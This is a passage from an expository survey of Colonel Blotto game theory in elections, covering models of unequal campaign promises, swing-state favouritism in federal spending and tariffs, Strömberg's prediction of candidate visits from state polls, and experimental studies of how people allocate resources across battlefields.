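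A candidate who promises every voter the same amount can be beaten. If one candidate offers everyone 1 unit, the other can spend the same total by offering 1.25 units to 80% of voters and nothing to the rest, and win 80% of the vote. An opponent who foresaw this plan could beat it too.

In equilibrium, each offer is equally likely to be anything between 0 and twice the average, here 2 units, as in the classic game with equal budgets. A rival's chance of winning a voter is then proportional to the size of its offer, so the rival gains nothing by favouring particular voters.

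Candidates make unequal offers to identical voters because a rival could exploit any predictable plan. In a large electorate, chance determines which voters get which offers, but the overall distribution is nearly the same every time, with about a tenth of voters offered less than 0.2 and about a tenth offered more than 1.8.

Promises become more unequal as more candidates run. With three candidates under plurality voting, an offer has to beat two others, and the same reasoning gives offers of up to 3 units, half of them below 0.75. Myerson found the most unequal promises under voting rules that guarantee minorities some seats in multi-seat elections, presumably because a candidate can then win with a small group of well-rewarded supporters. Using the same model, Giertz found that plurality voting and proportional representation lead to identical promises but that incomes after the election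 are more unequal under plurality voting.

### How unequal the promised division is

Independent draws meet the budget only on average. In *Distributive Politics and Electoral Competition*, Laslier and Picard (2002) instead took a fixed number of voters and required every plan to meet the budget exactly. They extended Gross and Wagner's hemisphere method by replacing its triangle with a polygon with equal sides, one for each voter. A voter's share of the budget is proportional to the distance between that voter's side and a randomly chosen point.

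Each voter's share is again equally likely to be anything from zero to twice the average. Laslier and Picard proved that any plan with this property is optimal for a party that wants as many votes as possible, and that no optimal plan gives a voter more than twice the average. They suspected, but could not prove, that all optimal plans have this property.

The table compares the resulting inequality in a large electorate with the inequality under an equal division and under Myerson's independent draws. The figures for Myerson's draws follow directly from the uniform distribution. The Gini index is 0 if everyone gets the same and close to 1 if one person gets everything.

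| Division of the budget | Share of the poorest 20% | Share of the poorest half | Share of the richest 20% | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% | 50% | 20% | 0 |
| Laslier and Picard's polygon | 5.3% | 25% | 34.7% | 0.32 |
| Myerson's independent draws | 4% | 25% | 36% | 0.33 |

Laslier and Picard consider this a limited amount of inequality. Majority voting alone would allow far more, since almost any division can lose to one that takes money from a single voter and gives everyone else slightly more. Still, the favoured half of the electorate gets three times as much as the other half, even though both halves have the same needs and claims.

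### Local benefits against public goods

Lizzeri and Persico (2001), in *The Provision of Public Goods Under Alternative Electoral Incentives*, added a choice that can make everyone worse off, so unequal promises can do more than move money between voters. Every voter has one unit of money. A candidate can offer either to collect all of it and provide a public good worth G to each voter, or to tax some voters and pay others. The public good is the better use of the money when G is greater than 1.

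Suppose that G is 1.5 and one candidate promises the public good. The other can win by taxing away everything that slightly more than a third of the voters have and leaving the rest with slightly more than 1.5 units each. If G is 1.75, the same tactic can win over just under 57% of the voters, which is still a majority. The tactic fails only when G exceeds 2, and both candidates then promise the public good. When G is between 1 and 2, there is no pure-strategy equilibrium, and candidates randomise both whether to offer the public good and which voters to pay.

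The result depends on what candidates gain from extra votes. As the public good becomes more valuable, the majority a candidate can win through redistribution shrinks from 67% to 57%. This doesn't matter to a candidate who only needs to win, but it makes redistribution less attractive if parties share power in proportion to their votes. Lizzeri and Persico therefore find that proportional systems do better when the public good is very valuable, and winner-take-all systems do better when it is worth only slightly more than cash.

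The Electoral College makes the problem worse, because a candidate can win with half of the voters in half of the states, or about a quarter of the electorate. If all states are the same size and the public good is worth 3 units, a rival can defeat it by promising 3.5 units to 52% of the voters in 52% of the states. These voters make up 27% of the electorate, so the promises cost 0.95 units per voter, which the budget can cover. In a national popular vote, no such plan could defeat the same public good.

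A large number of candidates has a similar effect. In *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems* (1999), Myerson considers a public good that competes with a budget of one euro per voter. With five equally serious candidates under plurality voting, a fifth of the vote is an average result, so all the candidates promise the public good only if it is worth at least five euros to each voter. Under approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, the threshold stays at two euros however many candidates run.

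There is little direct evidence for these predictions. Lizzeri and Persico cite a 1999 comparison of countries by Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, which found weak support for the idea that majoritarian elections lead to fewer public goods. Targeting money may also be less harmful than it looks. Roberson's *Pork-Barrel Politics, Discriminatory Policies and Fiscal Federalism* (2006) models parties that choose which districts get local projects and which pay for them. The parties pass up some projects worth more than they cost, but the waste is smaller when the available policies let them discriminate more finely between districts.

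### Investing in states a party expects to lose

In 2005, the Democratic National Committee replaced a strategy that concentrated on battleground states, where either party might win, with a "50-state strategy". It reasoned that campaign spending has lasting effects, so money spent in a hopeless state now could help in later elections. This changes the Blotto game, because spending on a battlefield may be worthwhile even if it is lost today.

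Kovenock and Roberson (2009), in *Is the 50-State Strategy Optimal?*, modelled such spending as an investment that carries over to future campaigns. They concluded that parties were unlikely to adopt either strategy in equilibrium and would use a hybrid of the two. Neither extreme would be stable. If one party ignored its rival's safe states altogether, the rival could leave them undefended and move that money to the battlegrounds, but a modest investment in those states would then start to look attractive to the first party.

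A party that spends some money in states it expects to lose may therefore be planning for later elections, which a model of a single election would wrongly treat as a mistake. The spending could also be ornamental in Bartels's sense, meant to keep local party workers happy. A researcher could try to tell these motives apart by checking whether the money pays for things that last, such as voter lists and permanent staff, or for rallies in the final week.

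### Do battleground states get more from the government?

Presidents can offer voters benefits as well as promises, and the Electoral College gives them a reason to favour battleground states. In the 2024 research guide *The Electoral College*, Strömberg describes the evidence on federal spending as mixed. Douglas Kriner and Andrew Reeves (2015) found that battleground states got more money, but Valentino Larcinese, James Snyder and Cecilia Testa (2013) did not. Strömberg suggests that spending may have become more political over time, since the studies that find an effect tend to cover more recent years. Congress also mainly decides where federal money goes, so a president who wants to favour a state may be unable to.

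The results are clearer where presidents have more control, as with federal disaster relief. This relief requires a presidential declaration, and a 1988 law greatly expanded presidents' authority to issue one. Researchers can compare states with similar storm damage and economic need, so differences in need are less likely to explain which states received help. Studies of thousands of declarations find that presidents systematically favoured battleground states and that this pattern emerged after 1988, which makes it more likely that presidential discretion is the cause.

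Trade policy shows a similar bias. Pablo Fajgelbaum and colleagues (2020) found that the US import tariffs of 2018 favoured industries concentrated in politically competitive areas. Paola Conconi and colleagues (2017) found that between 1995 and 2014, US presidents were more likely to start a World Trade Organization dispute over an important industry in a swing state, particularly when they faced re-election.

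*A Swing-State Theorem, with Evidence* (Ma and McLaren, 2018) gives an example from Florida. After a free-trade agreement let in cheap winter tomatoes from Mexico, Florida growers asked the Clinton administration for help. In October 1996, a month before the presidential election, Mexico agreed to a minimum price. One official explained that "Florida has 25 electoral votes, and Mexico doesn't."

Ma and McLaren also estimated the size of the bias. In their model, voters care about policy but also lean towards one party, and people in the same state tend to lean the same way. In a strongly partisan state, a better tariff doesn't change who wins, so neither party gains by offering one. If the parties can predict every state's result, they may set policy entirely for the swing state. If they are less certain, they also give some weight to voters in other states.

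Ma and McLaren estimate from the structure of US tariffs, controlling for other influences, that a voter outside the swing states counts for 77% as much as a voter in one. Suppose a tariff would benefit swing-state residents by $80 million and cost everyone else $100 million. With this weighting, the cost would count as only $77 million, so the tariff would go ahead even though the country would lose $20 million overall. Ma and McLaren describe this bias as orders of magnitude larger than the one found in studies of lobbying.

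The 77% figure depends on a model of how parties choose tariffs, and earlier studies of swing areas and tariffs in Australia, Canada and the United States had mixed results. Older findings on spending were also fragile. Gavin Wright argued in 1974 that swing states got more money under the New Deal, but John Wallis suggested in 1998 that Nevada alone might explain this result. Nevada was a swing state, but it also had a powerful senator.

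This is good evidence that presidents respond to the Electoral College, but weaker evidence that they are playing a Blotto game. A challenger cannot declare disasters or set tariffs, so the data show how one side allocates benefits but not what the other side offered.

### Party programmes as Blotto allocations

Party programmes show which issues each side chose to emphasise. In *Elephants, Donkeys, and Colonel Blotto*, Yamshchikov and Rezagholi (2018) treated seven groups of issues, including the economy, social policy and foreign policy, as battlefields, and the space each party gave to each group as its allocation. They trained seven text classifiers on British, Canadian and American programmes that researchers had already labelled by topic, then applied them to Democratic and Republican programmes going back to 1960. Each classifier was right about 70% of the time.

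Yamshchikov and Rezagholi count a party as winning an issue if it devotes a larger share of its programme to that issue than its rival does. They report that most elections had a score of 4:3 and that the party with the higher score usually won the presidency. They saw this as support for a Blotto model.

But tossing a coin for each of seven issues would also produce a 4:3 split about 55% of the time. There were only 15 presidential elections between 1960 and 2016, and someone guessing at random would have had a 50% chance of calling most of them correctly. When two parties give an issue nearly the same space, classifiers with 70% accuracy could easily misidentify which party gives it more.

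Yamshchikov and Rezagholi then simulated a game with seven issues and 20 elections. Voters care about only some issues in each election, and an issue is less likely to matter if it has mattered recently. After each election, both parties move part of the way towards the other's previous allocation on the issues that mattered. The simulated parties take turns leading on an issue, much as the real ones do. Yamshchikov and Rezagholi compared the simulated and real curves by eye, and did not measure how closely they agree or test the model against a simpler one.

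The simulation also departs from Blotto in two important ways. The party with the higher total spending on the active issues wins the election, so a large lead on one issue can make up for small deficits on several others. Because the simulations assume equal budgets, every election in which all seven issues mattered would be a tie. The parties also imitate each other, whereas players in a Blotto equilibrium have to be unpredictable.

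The real programmes are more informative on this point. The two parties stayed fairly close on each issue, which surprised Yamshchikov and Rezagholi. If both had drawn their allocations independently from the classic game's uniform distribution, the gap between them on an issue would average two thirds of the space that a typical issue gets. Their closeness suggests that they were responding to the same events or copying each other rather than randomising.

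### How to look for random inequality

Models in which candidates don't randomise also predict that swing states do well. In Ma and McLaren's model, the advantage comes from partisan leanings. *Distributive politics* (Osborne 2025) describes a model in which candidates are unsure of voters' preferences, so a slightly larger offer makes a voter only slightly more likely to switch. This removes the need for mixed strategies. When an equilibrium exists, both candidates propose the same distribution, and in simple examples swing voters and those more likely to be pivotal get more. Evidence that battleground states do better on average therefore can't distinguish these models from Blotto. In Myerson's version of Blotto, where all voters are identical, no group has an advantage on average.

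The two kinds of model make different predictions about similar voters. If several states have the same size and needs and are equally competitive, a candidate who doesn't randomise should offer them all about the same, while one playing Myerson's equilibrium would offer some almost nothing and others nearly twice the average. Under Myerson's equilibrium, the favoured states should also change from one election to the next. If one state does better than its equals year after year, a powerful senator or an unmeasured need is a likelier explanation than randomisation.

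Comparing both candidates' offers would be a stronger test, because unmeasured needs should affect both. The candidates' offers to each group match in Osborne's model but are unrelated in Myerson's. Government spending data can't be used for this comparison, because the loser's promises never take effect. Researchers would need detailed promises made by both sides before the election, such as lists of the roads and hospitals each party would build.

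Safe areas could provide another test. In his dissertation, *The Colonel Blotto game*, Roberson adds voters who are loyal to one party. Each party then tries to "poach" some of its opponent's loyal voters with generous offers and gives the rest nothing. The final policy becomes more unequal as the electorate becomes more polarised, that is, as the parties' loyal support becomes stronger and more evenly matched. If this is right, a governing party should give large grants to a few unpredictably chosen opposition strongholds and none to other, very similar ones. Small grants to all of them would suggest a model without randomisation.

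## Predicting candidate visits from state polls (2002–2024)

State polls estimate how close each state is while candidates are still planning their visits, information that was missing from the dispute over the 3/2's rule. David Strömberg, an economist at Stockholm University, used September polls to work out where two well-informed candidates should go, then checked where the actual candidates went. *Optimal Campaigning in Presidential Elections* (Strömberg 2002) recommends putting more resources into states that are likely to be both decisive in the Electoral College and very close.

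### Voters who swing together

Each candidate has the same number of campaign days to divide among the states, and wants the best possible chance of an Electoral College majority. In the version that Strömberg set out in a 2001 draft, a voter chooses the Democrat if

u(d) − u(r) ≥ l + s + n.

Here d and r are the days that the Democrat and the Republican spend in the voter's state, and u is the persuasive effect of those days. The voter's leaning towards the Republican is l, s is a statewide swing towards the Republican, and n is a national swing. The candidates know the distribution of leanings in each state, but they have to plan their visits before they learn either swing.

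Unlike the independent choices in Brams and Davis's model, these shared swings don't cancel out in a large state.

The value of one more day in a state follows in a few steps:

1. The day moves the state's vote by a small amount, u′(d), which shrinks as days add up.
2. That changes who carries the state only if the result would otherwise have been almost a tie.
3. Carrying the state changes who becomes president only if neither candidate has a majority without it.
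4. The day is therefore worth Q·u′(d), where Q measures how likely the state is to be decisive and nearly tied at once.
5. At the best allocation, a day is worth the same everywhere. If persuasion grows with the logarithm of days, u′(d) is 1/d, so the number of days in each state is proportional to its Q.

Whatever one candidate gains, the other loses, so both use the same weights and choose the same allocation. Their visits then cancel out.

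Suppose three states have equal electoral votes and independent swings of the same size, and one candidate has a 50% chance in each of the first two and a 90% chance in the third. A state is decisive when the other two split, which happens half the time for all three, so the states differ only in the chance of a near tie. With normally distributed swings, a near tie is 44% as likely in the third state as in either of the others. The weights are therefore 1, 1 and 0.44, and both candidates should make about 41%, 41% and 18% of their visits in the three states, even though one of them has only a 10% chance in the third.

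States can also differ in how often they are decisive. During the 2004 campaign, Slate considered a race for two out of three states in which George W. Bush had an 80% chance in Florida, 60% in Ohio and 20% in Pennsylvania, and concluded that both sides should spend their money in Ohio. Under Strömberg's rule, with the same independent swings, Ohio gets 48% of visits, Florida 29% and Pennsylvania 23%. Ohio still gets the most, but diminishing returns make it wasteful to visit only Ohio. Florida and Pennsylvania are equally lopsided, but Florida gets more visits because Bush is the overall favourite, which matches Snyder's result about the stronger party's safe districts. In 2000, the same effect favoured Michigan, a large state leaning towards Al Gore, who was slightly ahead in September.

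When one candidate has a big national lead, the possibility of a national swing changes which states are the best targets. Suppose the Republicans lead 60–40 in the national polls. If national opinion could not move, the best targets would be the states at 50–50. But a Democratic victory would probably require a large national swing, which would also bring the 60–40 states close to a tie. With swings of the size Strömberg estimated, the best targets are states where the Republicans lead by about 55–45.

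Strömberg checked the formula by simulating a million results for each election from 1988 to 2000 and counting how often each state was decisive and had a vote share between 49% and 51%. The counts and the formula's values, divided by electoral votes, had a correlation of 0.994. For 2000, Florida, Michigan, Pennsylvania, California and Ohio had the highest counts, and each met both conditions in 2.2% to 3.4% of the simulations. Among equally close states, the weights are roughly proportional to electoral votes.

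### Why neither candidate tosses a coin

Strömberg's model is a Blotto game with the majority objective, yet its solution is a definite allocation that each side could publish without harm.

One reason is that a small advantage in visits doesn't guarantee winning a state, as it would in the classic game. Strömberg's estimates for elections since 1988 imply that state swings have a standard deviation of about 3.1 percentage points of the vote, and national swings about 1.3. A visit that the other candidate doesn't match adds roughly 0.4 points to a candidate's vote share. In an evenly divided state, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to almost 55%. In a state where the candidate expects 55% of the vote, it raises the chance by less than two percentage points. A rival who knows the candidate's plan therefore can't be sure of taking a state by visiting it slightly more.

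The other reason is diminishing returns. A candidate who abandons a state gives up the most valuable days there and adds less valuable ones elsewhere.

In an example from Slate, Bush has to win both Florida and Ohio and has an even chance in each. He and John Kerry each have time for only one more visit, which raises the visitor's chance of winning that state by ten percentage points. Bush wins both states 25% of the time if they visit the same one, and 24% of the time if they visit different ones. Bush therefore wants to visit the same state as Kerry, and Kerry wants to avoid him, so each should toss a coin to choose a state. If they could divide their time between the states, and persuasion followed the logarithm of time spent, both could split it evenly instead.

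Strömberg's result therefore depends on returns diminishing fast enough for a candidate's best reply to be balanced. This condition could fail if visits had larger effects or polls were nearly perfect, but neither looks close to causing that at the effect sizes above.

### Visits in 2000 and 2004

To apply the model, Strömberg needed each state's expected result and the likely size of the swings. The 2001 draft estimated both from 672 state results in the 14 elections from 1948 to 2000. The forecasts combined national polls, economic growth and incumbency with each state's recent voting record and, from 1988, state polls. The forecast winner was wrong in 14% of states.

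The visit data came from records collected by the political scientist Daron Shaw. Outside the Beltway's *Against the Electoral College III* quotes the published paper's explanation of how visits were counted. Strömberg used polls from mid-September and left out visits earlier that month. A vice-presidential candidate's visit counted as half, so seven trips to Florida by Bush and six by Dick Cheney counted as ten visits. On this count, the two tickets together made 25.5 visits to Florida in 2000 and 52 in 2004, while Ohio's total rose from 15 to 41. Twenty-four states received no visits from either ticket in 2000, and 20 received none in 2004.

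Strömberg (2008), in *How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy*, reports a correlation of 0.9 between predicted and actual visits in both years. Strömberg estimated the size of the swings from votes and polls, then used the theory to predict the allocation of visits, without fitting the model to actual visits. The match is therefore much stronger evidence than the fit of the 1970s regressions, in which researchers chose the exponent that best matched the campaign records.

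The prediction does depend, though, on the assumption that persuasion follows the logarithm of days, because only then are visits proportional to Q. In the draft, Strömberg also estimated the response from election results. Returns diminished more slowly in that estimate than the logarithm implies, so a state with twice another's weight would get about seven times as many visits. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out the logarithm.

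The draft also shows that in 2000, Iowa, Illinois and Maine received more visits than the model predicted, and Colorado received fewer. Strömberg suggests that Maine may have attracted candidates because it divides its electoral votes by district. The campaigns may also have had information after September that the forecasts did not include.

### Would a list of large, close states do as well?

The draft also compares visits per electoral vote, which removes most of the correlation that any sensible rule would get from state size alone.

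| Election | Correlation for visits | Correlation for visits per electoral vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 1992 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 1996 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| 2000 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The model predicted visits far better than state size alone in 2000, but hardly better in 1996. Strömberg points out that 1988 and 1996 looked lopsided in September. In such a race, the leading candidate may want something other than the best chance of winning, such as a large margin, and both sides find it harder to tell which states matter. The figures before 2000 also cover only the presidential candidates' own visits. Still, the 0.9 in the published paper comes from two close elections, so it doesn't show that the model is as accurate in all elections.

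Closeness alone also predicts candidate visits well. In 2004, 16 closely divided states received 391 of the 431 campaign events, according to National Popular Vote (2025), a compilation by the group campaigning for the interstate compact. Choosing those states by the final result makes closeness look like a better predictor than it was, but campaign staff could have named most of them in September.

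Suppose 16 of 50 states receive all the visits, and a list names those 16 without their visit counts. By a rough calculation, the list's correlation with actual visits is 0.86 if the standard deviation of visits among the 16 is half their mean, and 0.64 if it equals the mean. Visits were quite uneven in 2004, when Florida received 52 and Ohio 41, but weighting the list by electoral votes would capture some of that variation. The weighted list's correlation would probably be fairly close to 0.9.

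The nearest published test is Mihaley's *Measuring the Strategic Value of States in the U.S. Electoral College* (2025), which multiplies a state's share of electoral votes by a score for how close its previous election was, from 0.5 for a tie to zero for a unanimous result. Regressions that include this measure explain 70% of the variation in campaign events in 2016 and 64% in 2020. Strömberg's correlation of 0.9 corresponds to 81%, even though Mihaley's regressions had the advantage of using four other variables and being fitted to the visits they were explaining. However, Mihaley's measure uses four-year-old results, while Strömberg had current polls.

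The score also penalises safe states too lightly. A state with 55 electoral votes that splits 62–38 scores 44% higher than a tied state with 29, so on its own the measure would rank California above Florida for candidate visits. Strömberg's model gives a state that far from a tie almost no weight in a close national race. Its main advantage over multiplying size by closeness is that it uses the accuracy of the polls to set how fast a state's value falls as the margin there widens.

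### Candidates who differ

In *Rally the Vote*, Jha (2025) objects that Strömberg's model assumes both candidates follow the same plan, choose it only once, and make equally persuasive visits. In the draft's separate figures for 2000, the correlation between predicted and actual visits was 0.90 for Republicans and 0.88 for Democrats, so a common plan was a good approximation that year. It fits 2016 less well. By Jha's count, Donald Trump held eight rallies in Colorado, six in Virginia and five in Wisconsin, while Hillary Clinton held none in those states.

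In Jha's own model, candidates decide where to go as the polls change, and the effect of a rally fades by about 28% a week. The model explains why candidates hold more rallies, and a larger share of them in close states, as election day approaches. Jha estimates that Trump's rallies raised his chance of winning by 33%, whereas those of Clinton, Barack Obama and Mitt Romney barely changed theirs, which would mean that the visits did not cancel out. But Jha infers each candidate's costs from the rallies, so the model's fit to those rallies is a weaker test than Strömberg's.

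The visit counts contain some noise. Mihaley notes that Tim Kaine, Clinton's running mate, made five trips to California, a safe Democratic state, to raise money. A model of persuasion would not be expected to predict those trips, even though the money may have paid for advertising in Florida.

### From California to Pennsylvania

According to Strömberg's 2024 guide, California and New York received the most candidate visits in 1976, with 12% and 10% of the total. In 2020, neither received any, and Florida and Pennsylvania received the most. Inequality in visits per voter, measured by the Gini index, more than doubled between 1976 and 2020. The pandemic reduced travel in 2020, but inequality had been nearly as high in 2016.

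Changes in record-keeping could have produced part of this increase, but the model's predictions, which don't depend on visit records, also became much more unequal. Strömberg then changed one part of the model at a time. Giving states electoral votes in exact proportion to their voters made virtually no difference, so the extra votes for small states don't explain the inequality. The largest cause is the winner-take-all rule in each state, whose effect has grown mainly because of political polarisation and better polling.

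Polarisation moved many states too far from 50–50 for a candidate to win them over. The estimates in the 2001 draft suggest that better polling makes state results more predictable. Unexpected state swings had a standard deviation of about 4.1 percentage points up to 1984 and 3.1 points from 1988, when Strömberg could use state polls. Allowing for national swings too, a state with an expected split of 55–45 was half as likely as an even state to end in a near tie in the earlier period, but only a third as likely in the later one. For a 60–40 state, this relative likelihood fell from 6% to 1%, so candidates can now write off such states before the campaign starts.

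Campaigns' neglect of a state may reinforce itself. The guide cites an estimate by Ryan Enos and Anthony Fowler that the 2012 campaigns raised turnout by seven to eight percentage points in heavily targeted states. In Strömberg's model, campaigning affects how people vote but not whether they vote.

For 2024, the guide identified Pennsylvania as the state most likely to be decisive and close, and predicted that visits would be as unequal as in 2020. *Presidential campaign events in 2024* (Otis, 2024) found that nearly all the events were in a few swing states. National Popular Vote's *19 States Received 0 Visits and 9 More States Received Just 1* lists 62 events in Pennsylvania, 45 in Michigan and 40 in North Carolina. Florida and Ohio, the centre of the 2004 campaign, had none.

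The model was right about Pennsylvania, but this was easy to predict because the state had the most electoral votes of any swing state. Dividing the 147 events in these three states in proportion to electoral votes would have given Pennsylvania 56, North Carolina 47 and Michigan 44. A simple list of swing states would also have been mostly right. The guide gives no predicted share of visits for each state in 2024, so it can't be used to test whether the model could explain why Pennsylvania got more than its proportional share and North Carolina less.

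### Visits under a national popular vote

Strömberg also used the model to simulate a direct popular vote, under which Q would depend on how many voters were close to changing their minds. In the three-state example, with state swings of 3.1 points, a candidate with a 90% chance of winning a state has an expected vote of only 54% there. If voters' leanings are equally varied in both, a state that splits 54–46 has almost as many voters close to changing their minds as one that splits 50–50. With equal populations, each state would therefore get about a third of the visits under a popular vote, compared with 41%, 41% and 18% under the Electoral College.

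The simulations for real states still show some inequality under a popular vote, though much less than under the present system. The 2001 draft estimated how many voters each state has near the dividing line from how strongly the state's results had responded to the economy, incumbency and candidates' home states. Larger states tended to respond less, which suggests that they had proportionally fewer such voters. On these estimates, large states would tend to get fewer visits per voter than small ones, although critics of a popular vote often fear that candidates would go only to the most populous places.

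## How people play Blotto games in experiments (2009–2026)

Strömberg had to estimate how wrong polls could be and how much a visit persuades voters, so a poor fit in any year could have come from the estimates rather than the theory. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the budgets, values and winning rule and explains them to the players. The researcher then calculates the equilibrium and compares it with what people do.

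### Reasoning a step or two ahead

In *Multi-Dimensional Iterative Reasoning in Action*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) asked 6,533 people to divide 120 troops over six equally valuable battlefields. Of these, 4,605 were students in 129 classes in 25 countries, and 1,928 were readers of Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper. Each person entered one allocation, which competed against the others. The side with more troops on a battlefield won it, and neither side won a tie. An entry's score was the average number of battlefields it won. The only reward was a public mention for the top three.

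Nobody could compare the more than 200 million possible entries. Arad and Rubinstein argue that people instead decide separately on a few features of their entry. The main one is how many battlefields to contest seriously, which invites a chain of reasoning:

1. The obvious entry puts 20 troops on every battlefield.
2. A player who expects this can put 24 troops on five battlefields and win all five.
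3. A player who expects the 24s can put 30 troops on four battlefields and win those.
4. Putting 40 troops on three battlefields beats the 30s there, but wins at most three battlefields against anyone, so it is no longer clear that the extra step pays.

| Battlefields with more than 20 troops | Students | Average score | Newspaper readers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 2.24 | 11% | 2.04 |
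| Five | 8% | 3.15 | 14% | 2.92 |
| Four | 26% | 3.08 | 33% | 3.05 |
| Three | 22% | 2.95 | 22% | 2.89 |
| Two | 19% | 2.59 | 13% | 2.54 |
| One | 12% | 1.73 | 7% | 1.73 |

Most players also liked round numbers, and 62% of the amounts students chose ended in 0. A player who anticipates this can send 31 troops instead of 30. Position mattered too, although all the battlefields were equally valuable. Students left the last battlefield empty in 22% of entries, but each of the two middle ones in only 11%.

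The entry (2, 31, 31, 31, 23, 2) won among both the students and the newspaper readers. It exploits all three habits by concentrating troops on four battlefields, using amounts just above round numbers, and placing its weak battlefields at the ends, where others were weak too. Two troops at each end beat anyone who sent none or one there. Against the nine most popular entries, which made up more than a quarter of the students' choices, it wins an average of 4.2 of the six battlefields.

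These habits were similar across countries. In the 11 largest classes, spread over five countries, eight of the winning entries were rearrangements of one of two allocations.

Other evidence supports the idea that people were reasoning in steps. Students who split their troops evenly took a median of 113 seconds, compared with 192 seconds for those who chose four strong battlefields. The newspaper readers also played a game in which two people each ask for between 91 and 100 shekels. Each receives the amount they asked for, plus another 100 if it was exactly one shekel less than the other person's request. A request of 97, 98 or 99 suggests one to three steps of reasoning down from 100. About 55% of readers with four or five strong battlefields made such a request, compared with 35% of those with none. Arad and Penczynski, in *Multi-dimensional reasoning in competitive resource allocation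 games*, had teams of two play several resource allocation games and read the messages team-mates exchanged before choosing. The vast majority of players discussed general features of an allocation rather than the individual amounts.

### The winning entry against equilibrium play

Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski (2024), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game*, found a simple equilibrium for this game. Each player picks a whole number t from 0 to 40 at random, then puts t troops on each of three battlefields and 40 − t on each of the other three. An opponent who sends s troops to a battlefield, up to 40, wins it with probability s/41. Any division of the opponent's 120 troops that puts at most 40 on each battlefield wins 120/41, or about 2.93, battlefields on average.

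Against such a player, the winning entry would do no better than an even split. But among the students, the winning entry scored 3.83 and the even split 2.33, because most allocations were far more predictable than this equilibrium requires.

A single entry is usually weak evidence against equilibrium, because almost all sensible entries are consistent with it. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski prove that every allocation with at most 40 troops on each battlefield, including the winning one, belongs to some equilibrium. They can rule out entries that use only one or two battlefields, and 4.7% of students put all 120 troops on one. The range of scores is stronger evidence against equilibrium. In equilibrium, all the entries players use should have about the same average score, but the actual averages ranged from about 1 to 3.8.

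To get a sharper prediction, Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski simulated two players who, in each of 50 million rounds, chose the best reply to everything their opponent had done so far. The simulation ignored the order of the battlefields, which left 436,140 allocations. The winning allocation was the 47th to appear as a new best reply but ranked only 272nd by frequency at the end. It seems to be excellent against beginners but ordinary against experienced players.

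The even split came first in that final ranking, and seven other entries from the human top nine were among the simulation's top 30. An even split can thus be a beginner's first thought or one of several allocations an expert randomizes among, and researchers can't tell which from a single allocation.

### Do players overspend on large battlefields?

In elections, the battlefields have very different values. Duffy and Matros tested their theory of the sum and majority objectives on 144 students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each round, players divided 120 tokens among four battlefields under the lottery rule. Everyone played 20 rounds with each objective, against randomly changing opponents, and was paid for one round of each.

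Half of the players had battlefields worth 35, 30, 25 and 10 points. Any two of the three larger ones make a majority, so the smallest can never affect who wins. The other half had battlefields worth 45, 25, 20 and 10. There, a player needs either the largest and one other, or all three smaller ones, so the smaller ones are equally important.

| Value | Equilibrium, sum objective | Average bid | Equilibrium, majority objective | Average bid |
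|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First set:* 35 | 42 | 44.6 | 40 | 34.7 |
| 30 | 36 | 39.7 | 40 | 45.1 |
| 25 | 30 | 27.7 | 40 | 35.9 |
| 10 | 12 | 8.0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| *Second set:* 45 | 54 | 60.1 | 60 | 58.9 |
| 25 | 30 | 31.8 | 20 | 22.7 |
| 20 | 24 | 19.1 | 20 | 19.4 |
| 10 | 12 | 9.0 | 20 | 18.9 |

Average bids are fairly close to equilibrium, and most of the differences between the two objectives are in the predicted direction. The clearest example is the battlefield worth 10. With the majority objective, players bid more than four times as much on it when it could decide the contest as when it couldn't. But more than half of the bids on it were above zero even when it couldn't affect the result.

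Spending on the largest battlefield is a much weaker guide to a player's objective. Players with the second set put about 60 tokens there under both objectives, although the equilibrium amount was 60 for winning a majority and 54 for the other objective. An observer who looked only at that battlefield would have concluded that they were always trying to win a majority. If campaigns behave similarly, their treatment of small states may be better evidence of their objective than their treatment of California.

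Under the sum objective, players spent more than a proportional share on the largest battlefield and less on the smallest. Fitting a concentration exponent to these averages gives about 1.4 for the first set and 1.3 for the second, while the theoretical value is exactly 1. The exponents for the 1960 presidential campaigns were 1.37 and 1.56. Some of the candidates' attention to large states could therefore reflect a general tendency to favour large prizes rather than the Electoral College.

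The pattern is different when the higher spender on a battlefield always wins it and players need a majority to win the round. In *Majoritarian Blotto Contests with Asymmetric Battlefields* (Montero, Possajennikov and colleagues, 2015), 148 students at the University of Nottingham played 45 rounds, each against the same opponent throughout. They had 120 tokens each and earned £0.50 for every round they won.

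In one of their games, the battlefields are worth 2, 1, 1 and 1. Suppose a player randomises as if only the expected total value won mattered, with up to 96 tokens on the large battlefield and up to 48 on each small one. An opponent can put 72 tokens on the large battlefield and 48 on one small one. This wins the small one for certain and the large one 75% of the time, and the two together are worth a majority. To avoid this, players have to put more than a proportional share on the large battlefield.

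| Values of battlefields | Proportional share for the large one | Equilibrium share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 40% | 50% | 42% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 43% | 58% | 49% |

Players gave the large battlefield less than its equilibrium share in both games, and clearly more than its proportional share only in the game with five battlefields. Expressed as concentration exponents, the equilibrium shares are both close to 1.6, and the observed shares are about 1.1 and 1.2. Across the two experiments, players gave large battlefields moderate extra weight whether the predicted extra weight was zero or large, so an exponent a little above 1 is weak evidence for either objective.

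The players in Montero and colleagues' experiment also concentrated their tokens too often on the smallest set of battlefields that could win. In the two games with unequal battlefields, they did so in just under a third of rounds, compared with a predicted 6% to 8%. In a third game, with three equal battlefields, they ignored one of them 42% of the time, compared with about 7% in equilibrium. Dividing all the tokens between two battlefields is easy to exploit, although it looks efficient. If the opponent puts 60 tokens on each of two battlefields chosen at random, an allocation of 61, 58 and 1 wins two times in three.

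Montero and colleagues report a similar result from Mago and Sheremeta, whose players also needed to win two of three battlefields but had to pay for whatever they bid. These players bid on only two battlefields 35% of the time and spent more in total than the theory predicted. Experiments with fixed budgets can't detect such overspending.

### Weaker players and empty battlefields

Avrahami and Kareev (2009), in *Do the Weak Stand a Chance?*, studied whether weaker players concentrate their units on some battlefields and give up the rest. In each round, one battlefield was drawn at random from each player's allocation, and the player with more units on theirs won. The draws were separate for each player, so the order of the battlefields did not matter. Each pair played eight rounds.

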